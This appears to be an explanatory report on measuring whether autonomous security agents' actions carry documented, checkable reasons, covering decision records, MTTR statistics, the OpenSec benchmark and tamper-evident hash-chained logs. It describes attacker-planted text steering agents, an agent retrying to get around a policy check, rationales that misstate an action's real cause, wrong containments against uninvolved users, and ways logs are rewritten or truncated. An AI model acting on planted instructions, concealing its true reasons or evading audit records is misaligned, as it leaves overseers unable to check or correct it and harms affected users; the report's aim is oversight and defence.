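# Measuring whether autonomous systems' actions have documented justifications

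## What an autonomous action, a log and a recorded reason are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without waiting for a person to approve each step. Organisations use them to lock accounts, restart servers, reject applications and steer vehicles. Operators mostly judge these systems by results, such as how soon an incident ends. Some researchers instead study whether each action has a recorded reason that somebody else can look up and check, but they disagree on what to count.

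Suppose a security agent, a program that watches a company's network for attacks, locks an employee's account at 03:12 without human approval. The employee finds out when she tries to log in at eight. Such locks are ordinary. Microsoft's *automatic attack disruption*, a documentation page for the Defender security product, lists "disable user" among the automated responses and describes it as the automatic suspension of a compromised account. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an administrator can afterwards find the action in a central list, read the history of the attack around it, and switch the account back on.

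### Two entries for the same lock

The company's systems might keep this much about what happened:

```
03:12:04  host=directory-1  process=sec-agent-02  event=account.disable  target=user-4417  result=success
```

Or they might keep this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Disabled account user-4417 at 03:12:04; succeeded |
| Trigger | Alert on a sign-in from a new country |
| Evidence seen | Sign-in from Manchester at 02:31; sign-in from Singapore at 03:09; new rule at 03:11 forwarding all mail to an outside address |
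| Rule applied | Identity policy, version 7, clause 4: an agent may disable an account after two sign-ins too far apart for one traveller, plus one further sign of compromise |
| Alternatives rejected | Force a password reset (would leave the open session running); page the on-call analyst (expected wait 25 minutes) |
| Reason | The sign-ins and the forwarding rule point to stolen credentials, and a lock stops the forwarding at once |
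| Approver | None; clause 4 requires none |

The log line records all six things that *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an audit record to establish: the type of event, its time, its place (the machine), its source (the process), its outcome, and the identities involved (here, the account affected). None of these is a reason for the action. The closest thing to a reason is the access rule that the event invoked, which the catalogue lists only as an optional addition.

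The employee, by contrast, wants to know why her account was locked, whether a password reset would have been enough, and who allowed a program to do this. The log line doesn't contain the answers. The decision record does, and it gives her enough detail to dispute them. She can look up both sign-ins to see whether one came through the company's own remote-access service, and she can read clause 4. But she can't tell from the record whether the evidence field lists everything the agent saw, or whether the reason field describes how the agent actually decided to lock the account.

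*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) centres on the same contrast between recording an event and recording a decision. An event log would show that a summarising program ran at 10:15. A decision record would also show that it ran because an older version failed a trust rule and a cloud service would have broken a rule on where data may go. Chernov's record, the "decision artifact", has seven parts: the request, the versions of the policies evaluated, the circumstances at the time, the candidates, the chosen plan, the rejected alternatives with the rule or criterion that excluded each, and the evidence for ranking the chosen plan first.

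Chernov tested the idea on decisions drawn from a public library of policies for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. An auditor could answer all six of the paper's audit questions from the artifact, but only two from a log of accepted and refused requests. Chernov both chose the questions and designed the artifact, so the result illustrates the difference between artifact and log more than it measures it. The paper's sample artifact lists two rejected candidates and the ground for rejecting each, but it has no field for the ranking evidence. It is therefore sufficient only when the rules leave a single candidate.

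### The terms

An agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a link to the staff directory, a payment service or a command line. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by six security agencies from five countries, similarly describes agents as relying on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. Because the model chooses the actions, the reasons for them are hard to record. A fixed script that locks an account after ten wrong passwords always does so for the same reason, which is written in the script. But when a model locks an account after weighing an alert, two sign-ins and a forwarding rule, the reason may not exist anywhere unless something records it at the time. In its notice of the guidance, the US Cybersecurity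 and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), listed accountability gaps among the risks that agents bring. The trade outlet TechInformed reported that the agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning and decisions as well as its inputs and outputs.

Recording everything an agent does would be expensive, so an organisation has to decide which actions must leave a record. These actions, such as a payment, a deletion or an account lock, are "in scope". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls them policy-relevant actions and includes tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and hand-overs from one agent to another. NIST lets each organisation choose its own list, and mentions systems that could log every file access but do so only in particular circumstances because of the load. It requires the organisation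 to explain in writing why the event types on its list will be enough for later investigations, but not to record a reason for each event.

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes. NIST's glossary of security terms defines *audit log* in much the same way. An audit trail is a log that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can reconstruct and check what happened. Under one of NIST's definitions of *audit trail*, the record must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from its beginning to its result. An investigator with a good trail can often guess at a reason. If the alert, the two sign-ins and the forwarding rule all appear in the minutes before 03:12, the reason for the lock is fairly clear. But the investigator has inferred that reason, and the trail contains nothing to check it against.

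A decision record is an entry that states the action, what it was based on and why the agent chose it. The name isn't settled. Chernov's artifact is one version. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes "decision journals", which hold the execution context, reasoning traces, policy conditions, inputs and resulting actions, along with any human approvals and overrides. The trade publication TechTarget writes of a "decision trail", which also includes what the human reviewer saw. In its hiring example, a recruiter makes the final call but may be working from a summary or score that software produced. In the lock example, if an analyst had pressed "approve" at 03:12 on a screen showing only the words "suspicious sign-in", her name in the approver field would be little evidence that she had reviewed the reasons for the lock.

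The rationale is the reason given in a decision record, whoever or whatever wrote it. The agent's model may write it before or after the agent acts. An engineer may have written it months earlier, as a template that the software fills in with names and times.

An authorization record identifies the rule or approval that permitted an action, and comes from a component other than the agent's model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of entry an "evidence record". It contains the policy clauses that produced a decision to allow or interrupt an action, and is designed so that anyone who re-evaluates the recorded policy, action and context gets the same decision. For the account lock, the entry might contain little more than "version 7, clause 4, allow, no approval needed". This shows whether the agent was allowed to lock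 the account, but not why it did so, since the company's policy may also have permitted a forced password reset.

### Four questions about one action

A measure can ask four different things about the lock, and a system can do well on one and badly on the next.

The record may not contain every action. Suppose the agent can also reach the staff directory through a command line that the logging software does not monitor. A lock made that way leaves no entry, so nobody reading the record would know to look for the lock.

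The bare log line does not give a reason. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a collection of design patterns for agent software, shows how easily a reason can be lost between intention and code. Its audit-trail pattern calls for recording why the agent decided to act as well as what happened, but the sample code writes only a timestamp, a session identifier, the action's name and phase, and the text of any error, with no field for the reason.

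*Could someone check the reason?* A reason field that contains only "suspicious activity" is filled in but gives a reader nothing to look up. Nian and colleagues make this precise for rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. Testing a record against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the question is undecidable because the record lacks a field. Their example is a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can tell from it what the call did. They also prove, in a proposition they describe as not deep, that if the record omits a field that a rule needs, the rule stays undecidable however many events are logged. Clause 4, for example, requires a further sign of compromise, so without an evidence field, no number of entries could show whether the agent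 had one.

A reason that someone can check may still be a bad one. If the Singapore sign-in turns out to be the company's own remote-access service, the agent misread it, but the decision record was still useful because it let somebody find the mistake. A machine-checkable rule also does not determine whether the evidence was good enough to lock a person out of her work, since that judgment requires a standard and usually a human reader.

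A stated reason is usually called "faithful" if it reflects what produced the action. A decision record can miss the cause even when every field in it is accurate. Suppose the agent locked this account because an attacker's email told it to, then composed its reason from the sign-in data because that is what such entries normally contain. An auditor would confirm every line, since both sign-ins happened and clause 4 exists. A reason can also be faithful without being checkable. For example, "it looked suspicious" may be a faithful account of a careless decision.

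### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that writers on this subject often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

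In the running example, auditing is the examination that follows the employee's complaint. The company either had or lacked auditability at 03:12, whether or not anyone ever complains. It reaches accountability if it can establish whether the lock followed policy and, if not, whether the fault lies with the agent, the author of clause 4 or the supplier of the alert. A company may never audit an auditable system, and if it audits one that is not auditable, the auditors will be unable to establish these things.

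Good individual entries are not enough to make a log auditable. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first version of the email, that the agent tried again with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around the check. For the same reason, they argue that observability (the tracing and dashboards engineers use to watch running software) is not enough. A dashboard of prompts and tool names can leave out approvals, the identity of the caller and any protection against later changes. TechTarget similarly notes that dashboards can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

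Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is almost true by definition, given how they define the terms. It is less obvious in the everyday sense of "accountable", since a court or an angry customer can hold a company answerable for a lock that nobody can reconstruct. Without the evidence, however, nobody can judge which component failed or whether any rule was broken. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a deployed system from record to verdict; their experiments test the parts of an audit separately.

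### What people would measure, and where they disagree

There are four competing views on what to measure. People who focus on results would ask whether the 03:12 lock stopped the attack and how quickly, using figures such as mean time to resolve (MTTR), or whether the agent reduced alert fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many unimportant warnings. People who focus on actions would check whether the lock appears in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and what share of the actions in scope appear there. People who focus on reasons would measure the share of actions in scope whose record holds a reason that meets a stated standard. This measure has no settled name, but it can be called the "documented-justification rate". People who focus on permissions would look for the rule or approval that allowed the lock, and would want that entry to come from something other than the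 agent's own model.

The views differ on three questions. The first is whether the record is complete, since any action missing from it is also left out of percentages calculated from it. The second is whether the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the actions. The third is whether requiring records and reasons changes what agents and the people who run them do.

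## The case for judging autonomous systems by operational results

People who judge by results would call the 03:12 lock a good decision if it stopped a thief from reading the employee's mail, and a bad one if it only kept her from working. A recorded reason matters to them only if recording it leads to more good locks. The measures they use are older than agents. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, by Courtney Nash, traces mean time to repair (MTTR) to factories, where the same conveyor belt breaks in the same few ways and takes about as long to fix each time. Nash, who runs a public database of software incident reports, doubts that the measure still works for software.

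### The measures and their formulas

People disagree about what MTTR, an average, measures. Brown's *What is MTTR?*, a guide from the database company ClickHouse, lists four meanings of the R. "Repair" covers only the time spent on the fix, and "respond" runs from the alert until a person starts work. "Recovery" runs from the start of the incident until service returns, while "resolve" continues until someone has fixed the underlying cause. The same incident can therefore have an MTTR of five minutes or four hours. The table uses recovery, the most common meaning in software.

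| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean time to detect (MTTD) | Sum of (detection − start) ÷ incidents |
| Mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) | Sum of (responder engaged − alert fired) ÷ incidents |
| MTTR | Sum of (service restored − start) ÷ incidents |
| Autonomous closure rate | Cases closed with no human involvement ÷ all cases closed |
| False-positive rate | Harmless events flagged as threats ÷ all harmless events |
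| Alerts per analyst | Alerts that reach a person ÷ analysts on shift |
| Share dismissed unread | Alerts closed unopened ÷ all alerts closed |

The false-positive rate in the table is the share of harmless events that a detector flags. Security writers often use the term for the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, which can be very different. If a detector examines a million harmless events and ten attacks, and flags all ten attacks and 990 of the harmless events, its false-positive rate in the first sense is about 0.1%, yet 99% of its alerts are false. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found false-alert shares close to 99% in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation for attacks, and industry reports that put the share at 40–45%. According to the paper, a SOC often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day.

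The last two rows of the table are proxies for alert fatigue. The first measures workload, and the second measures a habit that fatigue may produce, much as doctors learn to click past medication warnings. Neither measures attention, since an analyst can open every alert without absorbing any of them. An analyst who dismisses alerts without reading them may also be working sensibly if she knows the rule that triggers them is broken.

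Companies set targets for operational results. *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company GitLab's public handbook, sets a target of under 30 minutes for MTTR, measured to the point when somebody has contained the harm. Vendors of security agents recommend similar measures. Torq's *AI SOC Metrics That Actually Matter* lists time to investigate, time to respond, autonomous closure rate, analyst hours saved, suppression of false positives, and the accuracy of the cases an agent passes to a person. None of these six measures shows whether the agent recorded a reason for its actions.

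### Why results might be enough

People gain or lose from what an autonomous system does, and an organisation can count many of these results without trusting anything the system writes about itself. For example, an agent might lock an employee's account because a forwarding rule is sending out her mail. The harm from stolen mail and the benefit of a timely lock are the same however well the agent justifies its action in writing. If it paged an analyst instead, the rule would keep sending out her mail during the wait.

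The best argument for this view comes from medicine. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* describes reliabilism, the position that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. Reliabilists argue that people should judge a machine-learning model by the same standard of evidence as any other medical intervention, and that this standard has never required knowing how the intervention works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

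Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence. A surgeon could have recorded that theory in a patient's notes as the reason for the operation, but clinical trials later showed it was false. A hospital that rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it will miss more diagnoses, and the reasons it gets instead may be wrong.

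The same argument applies to the account lock. A company could randomly assign half of its suspicious sign-ins to the agent and half to analysts, then count the stolen mailboxes and wrongly locked employees in each group. If the agent did better on both measures, requiring it to write down its reasons would hurt people whenever that made it slower or less accurate.

This argument confuses not knowing how something works with not knowing the reasons for using it. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not know what it does in the brain, but she knows why she is giving it to this patient. She writes down the diagnosis, and she can point to the trials. In the lock example, the two sign-ins, the forwarding rule and clause 4 correspond to the diagnosis, and they can be recorded without knowing how the model weighed them internally. Someone can therefore accept that accuracy matters more than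 explanation and still want a decision record.

Judging autonomous systems by their results also requires records. Testing justifies using a system only for the tasks it was tested on, so an organisation has to be able to find out what it used the system for. Test results also may not apply after a system changes, and a company can change an agent's model, instructions or tools in an afternoon. This is less of a problem with drugs, because next year's lithium is the same substance that researchers tested.

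*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that explanations produced after the fact can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, even when the explanations only approximate how the system reached its output. If so, someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations, at least where a person makes the final decision.

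### How far an average can be trusted

Two agents could each handle 5,000 alerts a month with the same MTTR, closure rate and number of alerts passed to analysts. If one writes a reason for every action and the other writes none, their documented-justification rates are 100% and 0%, but every row of the table is identical for both. The table therefore can't show whether an agent documents its reasons, even if it measures operational results well.

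MTTR does not measure results very well either. If nine incidents last 10 minutes each and one lasts 910, the average is 100 minutes, which is not close to the length of any of them. An agent that learns to prevent the nine short incidents cuts total downtime from 1,000 minutes to 910, but raises MTTR from 100 to 910. An agent that instead closes the long incident after 10 minutes, while the fault continues, lowers MTTR to 10 if nobody reopens the case. A manager who saw only the average would rate the second agent higher, even though only the first reduced downtime.

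The average also understates what customers experience, because far more of them try to use the service during a ten-hour outage than during a ten-minute one. In an example from Brooker (2026), half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The operator's MTTR is just over an hour, but the mean outage customers experience is about six hours. Weighting each of the ten incidents above by its length raises their average from 100 minutes to 829.

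MTTR is a noisy measure even of an operator's own speed. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random draw many times, to test whether MTTR would reveal an improvement known to exist. His data came from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to slides by Nash (2022).

Davidovič split a company's past incidents at random into two groups and shortened the incidents in one group, by 10% in the main test. He then compared the two groups' average durations, and repeated this many times. MTTR did not show the shortened group as about 10% faster nearly every time, as a good measure would have. It also often appeared to improve or worsen when he had changed nothing. Davidovič concluded that such statistics are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

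In the conference talk *Rethinking Reliability* (2022), Nash described repeating the experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR came out longer in about a third of the runs, even though the incidents had become shorter. She also found no link between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. One company's quarterly figures looked terrible because of a 116-hour incident during which, she says, the company was updating some logs and was not very worried.

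Most incidents are short and a few are very long, so MTTR, the average time to resolve an incident, depends heavily on whether a very long one happened to fall in the period. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) illustrates this by simulating 25 incidents a month from a distribution with a constant mean of 15 minutes. Over the first twelve months, the MTTR started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, fell steadily until the eighth, and then rose sharply in the twelfth. A manager would have taken these chance variations for a setback, a recovery and a crisis.

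How much data would fix this depends on how extreme the long incidents are. According to the blog, durations follow a power law, which would make giant incidents so common that MTTR trends carry no useful information. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a more recent analysis by jabenninghoff, argues for a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve. In that case, an organisation can average the logarithms to get the geometric mean, and a large enough sample will reveal a real change.

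The analysis simulated such data with a median of about 70 minutes and asked how often a standard statistical test would notice an improvement:

| True cut in duration | Incidents in each group | Improvement detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% of the time |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before a change and 40 years after it to confirm a 10% improvement. It could confirm a halving in two years. These figures are for the geometric mean. jabenninghoff agrees with Davidovič that organisations should stop using the arithmetic mean, but many still do. On Google's podcast *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum*, the host says that people still make decisions based on MTTR even though it makes no sense.

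Noise is a smaller problem for agents that handle alerts. Outages are rare, but a SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day could collect 8,000 durations in less than a day. If alert times vary about as widely as incident times, that would be enough to detect a 10% improvement. But more data doesn't help with cases the agent closed too early, because the measure counts them as successes.

### Fast and wrong

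An agent can also be quick because it acts before investigating. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests this with a simulated attack that starts with a phishing email and moves through stolen credentials and other machines to an attempt to steal data. At each of up to 15 steps, the agent can search logs, open an email or an alert, or try to contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. Some of the evidence contains text the attacker planted to steer the agent. The scoring counts only what the agent did, not what it wrote about its containment.

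Barnes published the results in January 2026, based on 40 episodes each for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Newer models have since been released, so the percentages may not describe current models.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments preceded by a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first containment | Total score |
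|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 3.45 |

GPT-5.2 was easily the fastest of the four models, but it isolated, blocked or reset something harmless in 33 of its 40 episodes. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but roughly three in ten of each model's containments targeted uninvolved machines or users.

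The total score is no better a guide than speed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest score but also the fewest episodes with a mistake. The scoring gives a full point for each correct containment, deducts half a point for each wrong one up to a cap, and deducts nothing for letting the attacker continue. An agent that contains everything therefore scores well. Barnes warns against using the total alone to decide whether to deploy an agent.

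Sonnet's numbers, which Barnes reads as a sign of partial restraint, are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent can make a wrong containment only in an episode where it contains something. Sonnet acted in 25 episodes and made a mistake in 18 of them (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet waited much longer than GPT-5.2 before acting, but was hardly more likely to have checked trusted evidence about its target. Most of its advantage came from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing.

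The evidence column differs from the others in that it measures whether the agent looked before it acted. An auditor could establish this from the order of events in the log for a single action, including one that turned out well. This distinguishes a lock that was right by luck from one with some evidence behind it, though it doesn't show why the agent acted.

Judging by speed alone can also favor a less accurate system. Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, divided the work on each alert among several agents. One classifies the alert, others gather evidence from company systems, and one combines the findings into a report that an auditor can follow. This system had a false-positive figure of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but its median time per alert was 152.4 seconds rather than 44.6. A team that compared only times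 would have chosen the single agent, which was less accurate and left less for an auditor to read. The experiment can't establish that the fuller report improved accuracy, because the whole design changed at once. The false-positive figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper says the researchers computed it on alerts that the system had labelled as needing no action, which sounds more like a rate of missed threats.

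### Both kinds of measure on six alerts

In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) report both results and record-keeping for a small prototype agent they built to decide whether to escalate or close an alert. They compared it with a set of fixed rules. The agent used Mistral, a language model running on a local machine, and gave a rationale with each decision. A separate layer of software limited it to read-only actions and logged everything.

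The agent caught every real threat, while the rules caught 75%, and neither raised a false alarm. Simulated mean time to triage (which the paper abbreviates as MTTR) fell from 7.5 minutes to 6.0. All 12 of the agent's actions complied with policy and appeared in the log.

The test used only six alerts, all synthetic. A recall of 75% on a set that small means the rules missed one of four threats, so the whole difference in accuracy is a single alert. The record-keeping result is also weak evidence. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a layer that permits only read-only actions leaves an agent few ways to break a rule. The researchers did not grade the triage rationales. The prototype shows that a team can put both kinds of measure in one report, but it can't show whether they are correlated, because the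 log was complete throughout.

### Adding accuracy and reversals

Defenders of the results view have a good reply to much of this, which is to measure more results. Brigida (2025), in *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, recommends that teams track how many threats they catch and miss, and how often somebody reverses an initial decision. Brigida runs security operations at the vendor Expel and warns that a metric changes people's behaviour once it becomes a target. A chart of investigation times alone would have made his best analyst look like the worst on the team, because that analyst took longer than anyone else to investigate incidents. But the same analyst was also the quickest to spot them, sometimes within ten minutes and from an alert marked as low severity.

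The reversal rate is the share of decisions that someone later overturns. Using it together with accuracy addresses most of the failures above. GPT-5.2's speed in OpenSec would not impress readers who also saw the 82.5% figure, and an agent that closed cases early would have a higher reversal rate as people reopened them.

Operational results include an error only if somebody finds it. Suppose an agent locks 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers examine a random 200. They will find about 20 mistakes. The reversal rate is 2% if those mistakes are divided by all 1,000 decisions, but 10%, the true error rate, if they are divided by the 200 reviewed. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2% figure. If the company reviews only the locks that employees complain about, neither calculation gives the true rate, because some employees who were wrongly locked out will ask the help desk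 for a new password instead of complaining.

Reviewers also need evidence to judge a decision. Someone who has only the bare log line from 03:12 must reconstruct that evidence from other systems, some of which may have deleted it by then, or let the lock stand. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the agent decides well or that its records are too poor for anyone to prove it wrong.

Accuracy can also be temporary. Suppose the agent locks every account that signs in from Singapore, and for six months every such sign-in is an attack. Its score is perfect until the company opens an office there and the agent locks out the office's entire staff. A reviewer who had seen "sign-in from Singapore" repeatedly recorded as the only evidence could have noticed the problem months earlier.

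The employee wants to know about her own account, and she can't learn that from any of these rates. If the company tells her that the agent is right 95% of the time, she still can't tell whether her case is in the other 5%, or what she would have to show to prove it. Rates are also least informative about the most serious actions, because they are rare. An agent that has deleted two customer databases in a year has no meaningful error rate for deletions, and anyone deciding whether to let it delete a third has to look at why it deleted the first two.

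## The case for a complete, tamper-evident record of actions

Nobody can ask why an agent deleted two customer databases until a record shows that it deleted them. People who focus on actions therefore want to measure whether an outsider could reconstruct what an autonomous system did, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence since. This test doesn't measure the quality of an agent's decisions, so an agent that makes terrible ones still passes if an auditor can trace them all.

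Nian and colleagues give the most detailed version of this view, working backwards from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. The verdict has five parts: the action, its circumstances, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. For the 03:12 lock, the verdict might be that the agent disabled user-4417 on its second attempt, in line with clause 4, on a standing instruction from the security team, according to a signed log. The auditor can't complete this verdict if the log omits the first attempt or the instruction. The auditor could still complete it from a log that anyone could have edited, but would have little reason to believe it.

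### Five measures and a worked example

Nian and colleagues define measures for each part of the verdict. The compliance measure is the share of rules for which the record is sufficient to decide compliance, and it matters most to people who focus on permissions. The table shows five other measures, with figures for an invented week in which a security agent took 100 actions in scope.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
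|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Actions in scope with at least one recorded field ÷ all actions in scope | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9 |
| Record fidelity | Average, over recorded actions, of (required fields present ÷ required fields) | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases visible in the record ÷ phases that occurred | 36 ÷ 40 = 0.9 |
| Gap burden | Total length of the phases missing from the record | 203 steps |
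| Attribution completeness | Actions in scope with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all actions in scope | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 |

The log contains 90 of the 100 actions, so coverage is 0.9. Each entry has three of the six fields an auditor would need, so fidelity is 0.5. The entries might give the time, the machine and the name of the action, but not the account, the caller or the result. An action counts as covered if the log records even one field, so the company could truthfully report 90% coverage from a log that doesn't show whose accounts the agent locked.

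The fidelity formula leaves out the ten missing actions. The log holds 270 of the 600 fields in a complete record, or 45%, which is coverage multiplied by fidelity. Nian and colleagues keep the two measures separate because missing events and missing fields are different failures. But fidelity alone can rise when the log gets worse. Suppose half of the 90 entries had five fields and the other half had one, which also gives a fidelity of 0.5. If the company stopped logging the 45 poorly documented actions, fidelity would rise to 0.83, but the auditor would have no record of those actions.

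A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind, such as gathering evidence, retrying or waiting for approval. In the example, the log is missing three approvals of one step each and one investigation of 200 steps, so the gap burden is 203. If the investigation had also been one step, phase coverage would still be 0.9, but the gap burden would be 4. An organisation can measure the gap burden in time instead of steps, as long as it always uses the same unit.

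When a log shows no approval, an auditor measuring phase coverage can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open, but suggest that systems may need to mark where each phase begins and ends.

Attribution completeness concerns the chain from the component that carried out an action back to whoever started the task. In one example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A began the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. Because the chain is incomplete, the action doesn't count toward attribution completeness, but the recovered part counts toward a companion measure, the average length of chain recovered. An action missing from the log has no chain to recover, so attribution completeness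 can't exceed coverage.

### Integrity levels and the threshold for auditability

All of these figures assume that nobody has changed the log. Nian and colleagues grade protection against changes on four levels:

| Level | Name | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together |
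| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks its link with the next |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify entries without relying on the original system |

The order makes sense only if each level keeps the protections of the levels below it. If a company signed each entry but did not chain them together, an auditor could detect an altered entry but might miss a deleted one.

Nian and colleagues then define auditability as a set of thresholds. An agent's run is auditable if coverage, fidelity, phase coverage, policy decidability, attribution completeness and integrity level all reach the organisation's minimums and the gap burden stays within a maximum. The example week fails if the organisation requires 0.95 coverage, and passes on that measure if it requires 0.9. Unlike OpenSec's total score, these thresholds don't let a good result on one measure make up for a bad one on another, so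 complete coverage can't compensate for a log that anyone can edit.

The definition's strictness depends on the thresholds, and the paper gives no evidence on where to set them. One company could call its agents auditable at a fidelity of 0.95 and another at 0.4, so a claim of auditability means little unless the company publishes its thresholds.

A log could score perfectly on all of these measures without recording a reason for any action, unless one of the organisation's rules required one. Fidelity counts the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect, and an auditor can reconstruct a lock without knowing why the agent chose it. Nian and colleagues considered making interpretability a separate dimension but decided that fidelity largely captures it, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

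### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. The usual choice for logs, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, gives the rule as:

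```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS is a set of rules for writing an entry in one fixed form, so that a stray space or a different order of fields does not change the hash. Three entries from the night of the lock might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Read sign-in history of user-4417 | 9c1e… |
| 42 | Disabled user-4417 | 5b07… |
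| 43 | Sent notice to the help desk | e2a4… |

Suppose an administrator edits entry 42 so that it names a different account. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 42 now gets 71d8…, while entry 43 still contains e2a4…, so the auditor knows something changed. The administrator could put 71d8… into entry 43, but this changes the hash of entry 43, which then no longer matches the value in entry 44, so the administrator has to rewrite every later entry to hide one edit.

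Someone with full control of the database can rewrite the whole table and recompute its hashes, because computing a hash requires no secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for a separate service that authorizes and logs agents' actions. In this design, operators can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the table's latest hash with a copy stored elsewhere. The service lets them fetch the hash and store it where nobody can overwrite it. If they did so at 04:00, any later change to the 03:12 entry would produce a hash that differs from the stored copy.

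Signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, the administrator can still recompute the hashes but can't validly sign the rewritten entries. In Sharif's format, each signature covers the rest of its own entry, and the next entry's hash covers that signature, so swapping a signature later breaks the chain.

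The protection then depends on who holds the key, since an administrator who can use it can sign the false version too. Sharif lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own logs, but recommends that for other agents a separate component write the log with its own key, reasoning that this component has no incentive to leave anything out. The log is then independent of the agent but not of the company, which runs both and may have a strong incentive to hide a wrongful lock. A copy of the latest hash kept outside the company protects against the company as well, as long as the company made the copy before it had something to hide.

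Large systems also have to keep up with the number of events. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, signs incoming events in batches with a fast method and later seals the record of each run with a second signature. It can prove that entries have only been added to a log since an earlier check, not changed or removed. The proof's length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries is about twice as long as the proof for a log of a thousand.

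### What a valid chain leaves open

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, includes a small test of a signed chain. The checks caught a forged signature and changes to an entry's agent identity, model, time, tool or arguments. They did not catch the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Someone could therefore hide the most recent lock by cutting the log off before it.

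To detect truncation, Sharif proposes ending each session with a closing entry that contains a hash over the whole chain and, ideally, the number of entries. But someone who cuts off the end of the record removes the closing entry too. The session then looks as if the agent crashed, and an investigator has to work out whether it did or whether someone deleted the entries.

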